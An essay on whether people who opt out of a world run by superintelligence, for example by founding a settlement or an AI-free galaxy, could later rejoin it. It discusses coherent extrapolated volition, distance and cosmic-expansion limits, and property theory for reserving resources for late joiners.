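# Whether people who opt out can later rejoin a world transformed by superintelligence

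## What opting out and rejoining mean in an AI-run world

Many hopeful plans for a world transformed by advanced AI would let people opt out and keep their bodies, customs and laws while everyone else adopts stranger ways of living. The plans seldom cover people who opt out and later change their minds, or grandchildren who want what their grandparents turned down. By the time they ask to join, those who took part may think faster, live far longer, and have divided up most of the resources.

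Hardly anyone has written directly about opting out of an AI-run world and later rejoining it. Apart from a few paragraphs in longer essays on AI, the discussion is mostly in forum posts and old mailing-list messages, whose writers were often thinking aloud. These sources raise good questions but offer almost no evidence.

Suppose that 10,000 people opt out in year 0 and found a settlement. In year 60, a thousand residents, most of them born there, ask to join the outside world. A founder who chose the settlement at twenty is now eighty. A woman who did not choose it, but whose parents brought her there at five, is now sixty-five.

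### Superintelligence and idealized values

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected entities with greater-than-human intelligence to be created soon, and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. If such systems come to run the world's main institutions (courts, medicine, money, defence), or to guarantee that those institutions work, we can call the result the AI order. Rejoining means entering the transformed world after opting out of it, or after being born to people who did. A late joiner is someone who enters after others have lived there for years or generations.

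A superintelligence that did whatever people asked would quickly run into trouble, because people ask for things based on bad information. This makes it appealing to aim instead at idealized values, which are what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper brings lemonade, because the friend would want it if they saw inside the refrigerator. People's wishes can also change when they spend more time with the arguments or come to know themselves better. Someone bent on revenge, for example, might drop it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

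Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everybody at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI act on the idealized values on which humanity would agree. The wishes that count are those we would have if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* puts it. "Coherent" means the AI acts only where those wishes converge. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone, however well informed, would object to that, but it should not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, on which people would still disagree. Arbital adds that this need not work like a majority vote, since a few people with a strong idealized preference can outweigh many with a weak one.

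That last feature should give some comfort to a minority that wants to be left in peace, but not complete comfort. Suppose a man says he wants to grow old and die at eighty. If the AI calculates that a better-informed version of him would choose treatment, his actual refusal carries little weight of its own. CEV leaves it to the calculation to decide whether dying at eighty is like choosing a pizza topping or like drinking juice he doesn't know is poisoned. A defender can reply that the man's idealized self might well want his present choices respected, and that may be true. But he has no way to check, and since he would lose any argument with a superintelligence, he has reason to want a right that doesn't depend on winning one.

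CEV also excludes children born in the settlement after year 0, because Arbital defines it over the humans who exist when the AI starts its work. Those children's interests count only through what earlier people would have wanted for them.

### An old argument among the Extropians

People were arguing about this before CEV had a name. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the Extropians as a California-centred group of futurists who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. Their mailing list focused on the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms everything, and a smaller topic was who would be left out of it.

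Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, reassured readers that anyone who, "once superintelligent, wants to stay in their physical body" would undoubtedly get permission. Oddly, this puts enhancement before the choice, so only people who are already superintelligent can choose to stay in their bodies. This anticipates the logic of idealized values by eight years.

Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Uploading, that's needed*, wrote that he would not be surprised if the singularity affected only a minority, while everyone else lived fairly normal lives in the shadow of vastly stronger beings. He thought some people would stay behind because they adapted too slowly, did not see it coming, did not care, lacked the money, or refused. Only those who refused would strictly have opted out, but the others would end up in the same position. Anyone drafting a promise that people can return therefore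 has to decide whether it covers someone who stayed out because she was poor.

In *Incomplete Singularity*, Adrian Tymes (2000) argued that the Industrial Revolution was a finite series of changes, which people could adopt gradually, whereas a singularity would be permanent flux. People would either keep upgrading or stay put and watch the others become incomprehensible to them. Latecomers therefore might not always catch up, because the changes may never settle down. Lee Corbin (2001), in *RE: Nano Forbes and Underdeveloped Nazis*, agreed that the Amish and similar groups would fall far behind, but noted that the more advanced world would also attract them. They would find an offer to repair a sick body harder to resist than electricity or the telephone. If Corbin is right, requests to rejoin may become more frequent as rejoining becomes harder.

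### Enhancement, institutions, contact

"Opting out" covers three refusals that people can combine as they like.

Declining enhancement means refusing changes to the body or brain that lengthen life or raise ability. A person can do this and still live in the AI-run world, using its hospitals and courts. If she changes her mind at fifty, she will face medical questions but few social ones, because she already knows how that world works.

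People who decline AI-run institutions live under other rules, with their own courts, schools and perhaps currency. This requires a group and usually a territory. Members may accept a good deal of medicine and still, after sixty years, hold certificates, marriages and property titles that have no validity outside the group.

Declining contact is the most complete form of opting out, because it cuts people off from news of what they are declining. John Grigg (2000), in *Re: Uploaded Amish*, describes a friend who grew up in one of Alaska's traditional Russian religious communities, found it stifling, and left to avoid a marriage her parents wanted. People from those communities came into town quite often, so she presumably knew that the town existed, that others lived differently there, and roughly how to get there. Someone in a sealed community knows none of this about the world outside.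 In the most extreme case people imagine, a whole galaxy is kept free of AI, and distance also becomes an obstacle to rejoining.

Most of the settlement's difficulties depend on which of these its founders refused. A promise that mentions only "opting out" doesn't specify what a person would be refusing, and therefore what they would be returning from.

### What grows while people are away

Three gaps widen with time: in abilities, in institutions and in resources.

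The gap in abilities comes from enhancement itself. If each improvement helps people to make the next one, the difference compounds, and as Sandberg observed, exponential growth makes differences grow exponentially too. Nobody knows the growth rates for minds, but incomes can illustrate the arithmetic. If two communities start with equal incomes and one grows at rate *h* while the other grows at a faster rate *g*, the ratio between them after *t* years is ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))^*t*. Suppose the settlement grows at 2% a year and the outside world at 10%, the rate that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cites in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. After 60 years the settlement is 3.3 times as rich as when it began, and the outside world is about 93 times as rich as the settlement. If the outside world grows at 20%,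 which Amodei calls a dream scenario for developing countries, the ratio passes 17,000. Nobody has seen such growth last for 60 years, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, of how a community can prosper by its own standards and still fall far behind the outside world.

The institutional gap is harder to measure. Laws, forms, schools and manners adapt to the people who use them. If everyone inside has an AI adviser or a much improved memory, nobody has a reason to keep procedures that work without these aids. A healthy, clever and well-funded newcomer from the settlement could then be unable to sign a lease, even if nobody meant any harm.

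Some resources, such as land on Earth, don't grow, so once the early joiners have divided them, later prosperity won't create more for people who rejoin. Some proposals would divide much more than land. *Stratified Utopia* proposes splitting the cosmos into shells, with the nearest serving ordinary human values and the distant ones serving exotic values. This is a neat way to keep the two groups apart, but it suits people whose values don't change. A settler who adopts exotic values in year 60 would be switching groups after the cosmos had already been divided.

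A gap can leave a late joiner with a relative or an absolute disadvantage. She has a relative disadvantage if she gets the same treatment as everyone else, with the same result, but owns less land than the early joiners. She has an absolute disadvantage if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, for example because a treatment works fully only in childhood and she is sixty-five. The second case involves a closing window, a period after which a benefit can no longer be had in full, however much help is given. Generosity can greatly reduce a relative disadvantage, but it can only compensate someone for a window that has already closed.

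### Being allowed in and being able to come in

The simplest way to promise people that they can rejoin is a rule that nobody will stop them. Sandberg (2000), replying to Tymes in *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, explained why this is not enough. Sandberg considered a society with no strong rules against rising, where rising takes only will, ambition and ability. Some people still remain at the bottom. "The door is open", but they think it is closed or too hard to get through, or they think that staying is good. Sandberg thought that handing out money or rights would not fix this, though a more optimistic social climate might raise ambition.

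The observation is useful, and the three groups in it need different things. People who wrongly think they can't leave need information. People who find leaving too hard need help, and here Sandberg gives up on money too early, because an eighty-year-old founder who wants to leave may need a ship, a doctor, a place to live and a year of patient help, all of which cost money. The promise is already working for people who think staying is good. From outside, the three groups look identical because they all stay.

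Whether the rules permit a resident to return is separate from whether that person is able to return at a given time. To be able to return, a resident must hear of the offer, understand it, get to the border, survive whatever treatment life inside requires, and be able to live there afterward. In year 60, all thousand applicants could have permission while only the youngest two hundred are able to return. Anyone who promises residents that they can return must, to be honest, make clear whether they are guaranteeing permission or ability.

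### Should there be a way out at all?

Writers who have thought about opting out start from different places, and the starting place affects how much they care about the way back.

Some contributors to online forums on AI defend a moral "right to normalcy", meaning that a person may insist on an ordinary life, in a biological body, on Earth, in physical reality, even when something far better is on offer. They usually compare this to North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, where outsiders mostly leave the inhabitants alone. A stronger version holds that justice requires this option, because a utopia is fair only if nobody ends up worse off than before, and letting people keep the life they had is the surest way to guarantee that. Supporters admit that "normal" is hard to define, since even modest economic growth, which counts as normal, produces an abnormal world after a few centuries.

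The more serious problem is that the right to normalcy seems to belong to individuals, while its protection covers an island. Critics of the island comparison have asked whether someone born there would have any realistic chance of leaving to join the strange people outside. The right doesn't settle this. It protects the people who want to stay, as its supporters intended.

Amodei starts from the opposite fear, that people will refuse the technology and suffer for it. Under the heading of "the opt-out problem", he describes a possible feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions, so the gap keeps growing and could end in a "dystopian underclass". He does not think it "ethically okay to coerce people", and proposes improving their scientific understanding instead, perhaps with AI's help. Sherwood News' *Another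 AI manifesto just dropped* presented these people as the biggest obstacle to his plan, but Amodei's concern is the harm to them, which he thinks would be a moral blemish on AI's achievements.

Amodei also expects the problem to "peter out over time", because movements against technology have historically been "more bark than bite" and most people eventually adopt new things, at least when the choice is an individual one. Technologies that do get held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be matters of collective decision. The historical pattern is reasonable evidence about shoppers and patients, who live surrounded by the technology they refused and can adopt it a year later at a lower price. It is much weaker evidence about the settlement, whose founders decided as a group and moved away, and whose children grew up without access to the technology. By Amodei's own distinction, their case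 looks more like nuclear power. The essay also mostly covers the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, far less than the settlement's sixty, and Amodei concedes that even in those years people who are behind won't fully catch up at first.

A third group would let people refuse, but only after teaching them about the choice. It argues that human brains and cultures did not develop to weigh living to eighty against living indefinitely, so simply offering the choice and recording the answer does not count as really asking. Sandberg had reached much the same view in 2000. Sandberg thought it completely fine to decline because of one's values, but expected ethical "posthumans", the term used for enhanced people, to make sure that others stayed behind for that reason and not from habit or false information. They would do this by giving people an unbiased picture of what they were missing.

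Teachers would disagree about what counts as an unbiased lesson. One would send the undecided person to a course in probability and another would send her to church, and each would call the result wisdom. A superintelligence that can explain the options clearly can probably also persuade people to choose the one it favors, which would make the lesson hard to distinguish from the coercion that Amodei rules out. It is still fair to ask for such a lesson, because a refusal made in ignorance is a poor reason to exclude someone for sixty years. But a lesson given in year 0 reaches only the founders, and most of the thousand people asking to rejoin in year 60 were not yet born then.

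## Choosing how separate the two worlds will be

The founders' choice of where to live largely determines what the thousand applicants will be able to do in year 60. A settlement behind a fence in Alaska, one around another star, and one in a galaxy that no signal can enter could all have the same constitution, with a clause promising that residents may return, but their actual ability to return would differ in each place.

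### Next door, far away, or sealed

The closest arrangement puts the two worlds side by side on Earth, with a border between them. Residents can visit the other side, go home if they dislike it, and try again later. The drawback is that the settlers can't forget what is on the other side. A founder's grandson with a bad heart knows that a hospital ten kilometres away could repair it. Only rules keep the worlds apart, and either government might relax them until the settlement is effectively a suburb of the other world, or close the border after a scandal.

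A distant but reachable settlement, around another star for example, has a delay that no government can remove. Nothing travels faster than light, so a request sent across *d* light years takes at least *d* years to arrive. The answer takes another *d* years, and the journey takes *d*/*v*, where *v* is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The total is 2*d* + *d*/*v*. At 100 light years, that is 300 years even with a ship travelling close to the speed of light. The thousand residents who ask in year 60 get their answer in year 260, after they have died, unless they live for centuries or can sleep through them. They arrive in year 360 at the earliest, or in year 1260 if the ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light.

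Two of those three centuries are spent requesting permission and waiting for the reply, and a drafter can remove both. If the people inside give permission in advance and leave a working ship at the settlement, residents can set off on the day they decide and arrive a century later. If the residents have to send for a ship, the request, the outward flight and the flight back take 300 years again, even with permission.

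No traffic or signals cross the boundary of a sealed settlement. The seal may be a rule enforced by a powerful guard, in which case return is forbidden, but someone could still lift the rule. If the seal is instead a distance too great for anything to cross, nobody can help the residents return.

### An AI-free galaxy

The most detailed plan for a sealed world is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, written around 2025 by Kaarel, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and "fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself until it outpaces humanity. Kaarel thinks nobody should start that process, but asks anyone who does to make sure that every person now alive can choose to live in a world without AGI.

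That world would be a galaxy with a permanent ban on AGI, except for the AI that enforces the ban. That AI would probably have to stay more capable than the residents forever, so the galaxy would be AI-free only in the sense that AI plays no other part in human life. Nothing outside may affect what happens inside, and residents probably shouldn't be able to see what happened elsewhere. They would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions adjusted to work without the people who stayed behind. Nobody outside would step in, even if the residents wasted the galaxy's resources, turned fascist, or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease.

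The plan has no procedure for leaving, and outsiders who won't prevent an extinction are unlikely to send a ship for one resident who wants to return. Kaarel takes far more care over the decision to enter. AI must not manipulate people before they choose, someone should undo any manipulation that has already happened, and ideally the question would go to "the version of the person from the world before AGI". Such care makes sense for a choice that people can make only once, but a woman who chooses at twenty still can't know how she will feel about it at eighty.

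The plan leaves room for an exit because its central rule concerns influence coming in. If the enforcing AI carried a resident out and never reported back, those who stayed would know only that she had gone. Kaarel lists some optional extras that come close to this. People who die might wake up in another place that has no contact with the galaxy. Residents might also be able to "jointly request new services from the AIs", which could include passage out. Because the request would have to be joint, a single applicant would have a problem if her neighbours voted no. Kaarel is also wary of the extras, since each gives AI a larger part in human life.

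### Who could come back under each version

Kaarel's variants change the length of the ban and the number of copies of each person. The possibilities for rejoining differ considerably between these variants, the two kinds of seal, and the request system.

| Version | Who could enter the AI order | When | By request or by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, guarded seal | Nobody, unless the drafters add an exit | Never, as written | Neither |
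| Permanent ban, seal made by cosmic expansion | Nobody | Never | Neither, since no request would arrive |
| Permanent ban with a request system | Residents whom the AIs agree to carry out | After a joint request | Request |
| Ban of 100 or 1,000 years | Whoever is alive inside when it ends, if travel is also allowed | Year 100 or year 1,000 | Date |
| Two copies of each person | One copy of each founder never leaves; the other has only the rights above | Year 0 for the copy that stays | Neither |

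Kaarel gives two reasons for making the ban on AI temporary. People might want to keep the option of using AI once they have thought for much longer and become better at making decisions. It is also hard to define a permanent ban, which would have to specify, for example, whether it covers a person whose implants do most of her thinking. A definition that only has to last 1,000 years is easier to write. Kaarel would like residents to be able to become vastly more intelligent, provided they do it slowly and carefully. After 1,000 years, they might therefore be strange in their own ways, rather than just less advanced than the outside world.

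In the settlement, even the shorter ban would outlast most founders. A founder who arrived at twenty would be 120 when it ended, and the woman whose parents brought her at five would be 105. The thousand applicants in year 60 would have to wait forty years. The end of the ban would permit AI inside the galaxy, but a right to travel to the outside world and a place to live on arrival would need separate clauses.

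A fixed date for lifting the ban on AI is also hard on residents who are happy as they are, because they lose the protection they came for when everyone else does. It would be better to keep the ban and give any resident the right to ask to leave from a set date, such as year 100. I would also make the date much earlier than that, because a founder who regrets the move usually knows it well before her hundredth year there.

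### Returning to one's own copy

In the copying variant, nobody has to choose. Each person branches into two, and one copy moves to the galaxy while the other stays in the AI-run world. This assumes the AI order can copy people, which nobody can do today. Copying doesn't help the one in the settlement if she regrets moving, though it looks like an excellent hedge before the split because some version of her will take each option. After the split they are two people, so if she is miserable in year 60, her copy's happiness is no more hers than a twin sister's would be.

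If she does get back, she meets a woman who has her name, her parents and her memories up to the age of twenty, but who has since lived a different life for sixty years. They share one birth certificate. If the early joiners divided resources by head in year 0, the copy who stayed probably holds the share, and an official could sincerely say that the returning woman has already had hers. A promise that allows branching therefore has to state whether it creates one claim or two.

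No clause can determine how the two women will get along. In another post, *On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Kaarel guesses that versions of oneself that develop in isolation for long enough would find each other "silly". That guess is about something like a million years of growth, so sixty years might separate the women much less, though enhancement could cause a lot of change in that time. The copy could also be a late joiner's best guide, since she remembers exactly what the settler knew in year 0 and can explain everything from there. Most of the thousand applicants would have no such guide, because they were born in the settlement after the copying and have no copy outside.

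### When expansion closes the way back

Kaarel suggests a separation that nobody would have to enforce. The galaxy could be so far from all other intelligent activity that the expansion of the universe would prevent its residents from ever seeing any of it. The people who chose it might first spend a very long time in cryosleep, frozen and unconscious, until the time came to start their world.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating pace, and that distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light sent now toward a galaxy beyond a certain distance will never arrive, because the space ahead of it grows too fast. Cosmologists call that boundary the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, defines it as the distance light can travel from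 now until the end of the universe.

Distances here are measured as they stand today, which removes the effect of the universe's expansion from the arithmetic. Light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years in the whole of time. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, so light that leaves now can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion. A traveller who wants to come home has to fit both legs into that distance, so she can go at most about 8.2 billion light years, even if she travels at the speed of light and turns round on arrival. If she goes farther, she faces what Ord calls "eternal isolation from the Earth", and messages she sends from there will never reach home either.

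A traveller who intends to return can go only about half as far as a one-way traveller. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, only about one in eight of the galaxies that a one-way traveller could reach would allow a return. The distance limit for a return trip falls in proportion to the ship's speed, to about 4.1 billion light years at half the speed of light.

People who settle well within the limit still face a deadline for returning. By Ord's formula, settlers travelling at light speed to a galaxy 5 billion light years away would arrive about 6 billion years from now and would have to start for home by about 20 billion years from now. This deadline doesn't apply within the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together despite the expansion of the universe. A drafter who wants to give people a whole galaxy and still let them come back should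 pick one there.

Being physically able to return is worth very little to a person. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a rocket's crew could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years by their own clocks, because time passes more slowly aboard very fast ships, while billions of years would pass at home. If sixty years of change can leave a late joiner unable to sign a lease, someone who came back after billions of years would hardly be rejoining the same world.

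The expansion of the universe also separates the two worlds less reliably than it might seem. Distance from Earth isn't enough, because the people and AIs who stayed behind may spread and could settle in a neighbouring galaxy. For the worlds to stay separate, either those who stayed behind must leave an enormous region empty, or the sleepers must wait until expansion has cut their group of galaxies off from its neighbours. Ord estimates that this will happen about 150 billion years from now, more than ten times the present age of the universe.

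We can still see galaxies as they were before they crossed our event horizon, because their old light is still reaching us. According to *The Expanding Universe*, most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of the distant sky, have already crossed it.

A galaxy beyond the horizon fades and reddens over a very long time, and we never see its later history. Settlers with good telescopes would lose the ability to return home long before they lost sight of it. To keep them from seeing any of its activity, as Kaarel would prefer, the outside world would have to start that activity only in places already beyond their horizon.

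All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that if it weakens enough, there is no limit on how far travellers can go. Recent measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, hint that it is weakening. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits one simple model to these and other data and reports a 93.8% probability that expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. That figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions. In the version of the model that fits the data best, the universe doesn't collapse, and the result gives no date for a reversal.

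Other physicists are more cautious. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the method of analysis and that no decisive conclusion is possible yet. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe whose dark energy is constant. One of their 20 simulated observers still inferred a change consistent with DESI's, because matter is spread unevenly. Nobody should tell the founders that an expansion seal will certainly last forever, and it would be worse to tell their descendants that it will one day end.

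### What a seal protects, and what it costs

The argument for such a drastic separation is that it gives the people inside a life that AI hasn't shaped. Kaarel wants them to live "in a way properly determined by you", and fears that even a benign, highly capable AI would change their surroundings so much and so suddenly that it could break their ability to value things. People should have time to think about each major change before they make it. They also work out what matters together, so the plan offers them a populated world rather than a solitary one.

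A border on Earth can't fully provide this. A mathematician who could look up whether an AI has already proved her theorem is in a different position from one who can't. Parents who know that a cure exists across the border must decide whether to seek it every time a child falls ill, a decision parents in 1990 did not face. As long as people can send for help, someone will propose doing so after every bad winter, and only a seal would remove that option.

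Complete separation harms people who later change their minds and children who never made the choice. It also harms everyone if the design has a fault. Kaarel expects the enforcing AI to make many subtle decisions about what the ban means. If it gets an important one wrong in year 300, nobody outside can find out or correct it.

People could get much of the benefit of separation without making their choice irreversible. A settlement could block incoming signals and keep AI out of daily life, but still have a single one-way exit, with no way for people who leave to write back. Someone who favours a full seal could fairly object that the exit itself would change life inside, since every sick person would know it was there. That is a loss, but a smaller one than keeping someone inside for life because her neighbours don't want to be reminded that leaving is possible.

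The founders also don't need to hurry. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach every year, so waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies now within reach. The founders could live for 1,000 years in a place from which people can return, and those who still wanted a sealed galaxy could then go and find one. Their descendants would at least know what an AI-free life was like before they made it permanent. People could also delay any plan that sorts them by distance, such as the shells in *Stratified Utopia*.

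In the AI-free galaxy proposal, Kaarel allows for many galaxies with different rules, and suggests that each person might design at least one and invite copies of friends. One commenter pictured people scattering into a million or a billion galaxies according to exactly how much AI each wanted, and thought that "the unity of humanity would be lost". The commenter agreed that people need a buffer against AI they don't want, but hoped for something between perfect isolation and dragging everyone into the future.

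The value of unity is a matter of taste, and people who feel crowded by the AI order may not miss it. But the objection also has a practical side, because sealing all those galaxies would make each person guess how much AI she can live with and never let her change her choice. If the same communities were close together and let people move between them, their variety would make rejoining easier. A settler could spend ten years in a town with AI medicine and human courts before deciding whether to move somewhere with more AI.

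## Reserving resources for people who return later

A settler who gets home safely in year 60 will need something to live on. By then, the people who stayed behind will have had two generations to divide up the land, the energy and whatever they can reach in space, and every piece will have an owner who would rather keep it. If the founders want a share reserved for her, they should negotiate it in year 0, when it will be easier to get.

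### Changing sides after the division

*Stratified Utopia* assigns near shells of space to ordinary or "mundane" values and distant shells to exotic ones. This arrangement depends on the two sides wanting different things, so that each gives up only what it hardly wants. A family needs only so much land, while someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing can always use another galaxy and doesn't mind waiting for it.

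The essay models this as a small bargaining problem. The exotic side gets a fraction *x* of near resources and a fraction *y* of distant ones. The mundane side scores 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and the exotic side scores *x* + 100*y*. If they split everything in half, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. Two standard bargaining solutions give that division.

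Suppose a settler adopts exotic values in year 60. Her old side owns everything near Earth and none of the distant galaxies. By her new values those holdings are worth 1, compared with 50.5 if the two sides had split everything in half. She can't easily trade for galaxies, because their owners care as little for land near Earth as she now does, and the people who want her land have no galaxies to offer. The division works so well because it leaves each side with almost nothing the other wants, which is also why people who change sides do so badly under it.

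The exotic side could provide for people who join it later by reserving 1% of the distant resources for them, which would lower its score only from 100 to 99.

The essay proposes moving people when they die. Firewalls would keep those living near Earth from learning about the stranger regions, and anyone who would endorse the move on reflection would get a new life farther out after death. Alternatively, a person might branch into copies at several points in her life, with one copy staying and another moving. Both options give her somewhere to go, but neither gives her property there. A commenter asked whether someone who merely wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. The author replied that this was plausible, unless traditional people turned out not to mind "immortal robots" as neighbours.

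The author gives the whole arrangement about a 5% chance, based on multiplying four rough guesses. The lowest, 30%, is the chance that the division lasts once made. Binding contracts and strong defences would raise that number, but they would also make it harder for a convert to get anything, so a drafter who wants a stable division should put the exception for converts into the original contract.

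### A thousandth of an equal share

As part of a plan for an AI-free galaxy, Kaarel proposes in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* that everyone alive at the start should control at least 1/(1000 × *N*) of all accessible resources, where *N* is the world population in 2025. That is a thousandth of an equal share, and Kaarel would count any outcome that gave people less as a massive failure.

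Kaarel estimates that there are roughly ten reachable galaxies per person, or 10*N* in all. The minimum is then 10*N*/(1000*N*), a hundredth of a galaxy, so a hundred people could pool their minimums to get a whole one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts only about 4 billion reachable galaxies, or half a galaxy for each of 8 billion people. That lowers the minimum to a two-thousandth of a galaxy, so 2,000 people would have to pool theirs. Each person would still have plenty, since a two-thousandth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 50 million stars.

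Kaarel estimates that the 10,000 founders could claim 100 galaxies, but they need only one to live in. They could leave the other 99 outside as a reserve for anyone who comes back. Returning settlers would need this reserve because they can't bring their share of the sealed galaxy with them, and people outside could fairly say they had already taken their share and left it behind.

However, the minimum belongs only to people alive at the start, so most of the thousand applicants would have no claim of their own. They would depend on what the founders had kept and whether the founders had left it to them.

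### First come, first served

If nobody reserves anything, whoever gets to a resource first will keep it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a free-for-all in space could reward people for racing, even if they waste much of a star's energy to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light. *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in wealth. The applicants from the settlement are sixty years late, and a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that even a one-year delay would be decisive when economies grow exponentially.

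This rule also pressures people to join in year 0. Someone who isn't sure about the AI order would have to join at once, because opting out even for a while would put her claim at risk.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about what first comers owe to people who arrive after everything is owned. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke held that a man who works unowned land can make it his own, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Later writers call this condition the Lockean proviso. A strict reading would give the applicants a powerful claim, since there may be nothing unowned left by year 60.

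Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the strict reading would forbid anyone from ever claiming land. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find none left. Then Yann wronged her by taking the last piece. But if Yann wasn't entitled to that piece, then Xavier, who took the one before, left Yann with nothing he could rightfully take, and so wronged him. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick therefore proposed a weaker condition, under which people may take things as long as others don't end up worse off than if those things had stayed free for everyone to use.

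An AI order with cures for most diseases would easily pass that test for the people who live in it. It is less clear that it would pass for the settlers, who lost the chance to use the same land and energy and got none of the cures in return. Nozick also thought that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for a drink, even if there were other holes when he took it and they dried up later. But he thought a researcher who makes a new medicine from easily available chemicals, and sells it only on his own terms, leaves nobody worse off, because without him the medicine would not exist. Under Nozick's test, a woman of sixty-five who needs a treatment that people inside invented would therefore have no claim to it. She might have a claim to land or water, which nobody invented, but probably not to an equal share.

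David Schmidtz's *The Institution of Property* (1994) denies that latecomers lose out when first comers claim land. First comers did the hard work of clearing land and building towns, and people born centuries later live far better than they did. People overuse land left in common, so leaving it unowned doesn't preserve it for later generations. Schmidtz concludes that someone who cares about latecomers should often want first comers to claim things as property.

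Much of this argument applies here. The applicants would inherit sixty years of inventions that they did nothing to produce, and the race that Forethought describes is the kind of waste that ownership prevents. But Schmidtz shows only that somebody should own the galaxies. A trust for absent people could own some of them and prevent the waste equally well. Past latecomers also shared in the gains mostly by working for wages, and the applicants' labour may be worth very little in year 60.

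### Setting aside a fixed reserve

Suppose the founders leave a fund behind. It grows at a rate *r* and the outside economy grows at *g*, both compounding continuously. After *t* years the fund is exp(*rt*) times its original size and the economy is exp(*gt*) times its original size, so the fund's share of the economy is:

share(*t*) = share(0) × exp((*r* − *g*)*t*)

Only the difference between the two rates affects the share. Here is how the settlement's fund would change over sixty years if the economy grew at 10%.

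| Fund's yearly return | Size in year 60, compared with year 0 | Part of the original share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The same | 0.25% |
| 5% | 20 times | 5% |
| 8% | 122 times | 30% |
| 10% | 403 times | 100% |

An idle fund loses almost all its value relative to a growing economy, even if nobody takes money out of it. If the fund earns 8%, the applicants are more than a hundred times richer than the founders who saved for them, but still far behind the rest of the economy. Whether they have reason to complain depends on what they want to buy. They can afford plenty of medicine if it gets cheaper as the economy grows, but to buy a house by the sea they will have to bid against people whose money grew faster.

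A promise of a fixed dollar amount can become outdated in much less than sixty years. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the US government pays every citizen a dividend tied to the supply of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Someone who had negotiated a fixed $25,000 a year would receive less than 2% of the standard dividend in 2035.

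The total amount of raw matter, by contrast, doesn't grow, so one untouched galaxy out of 4 billion is the same fraction in year 60 as in year 0. It will be worth less than a galaxy where people have been building, but a late joiner who owns it can start building there.

It is therefore safest to word the reserve as a fraction of the total rather than a fixed amount. The 10,000 founders are about one 800,000th of the world's population, so equal per-person shares for all of them would total about 0.000125% of the economy. If the fund fell behind, the people inside could top it up every year and hardly notice.

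### Can anyone still catch up?

Whether a fund can keep pace is part of a wider dispute about a "permanent underclass". This is a popular name for people who own no capital when AI takes over all work and can never acquire any afterward.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, this correction stops. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest people at the transition, or their heirs, who save the most and invest for the long run.

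The worst consequence for a late joiner is that she can no longer work her way up. Immigrants have often arrived with very little and earned a living from their labour. Poor countries have similarly caught up by importing machines that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation, leaving countries' incomes per person roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. The settlement would be like a country that started with no capital.

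The argument also gives the settlers some reason for hope. Rich people spend some of their returns, so total wealth grows more slowly than a fund that spends nothing. Settlers who want nothing from the outside world for two generations could leave such a fund untouched. If capital earns 12% and its owners spend two points of that, total wealth grows at 10%. With continuous compounding, a fund that reinvested the full 12% would have 3.3 times its original share of total wealth after sixty years.

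But they may not get the full 12%. Trammell and Patel note that large investors tend to earn more than small ones, partly because small ones can't buy into private firms, which now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. So the founders would earn more from one large fund than from 10,000 small accounts.

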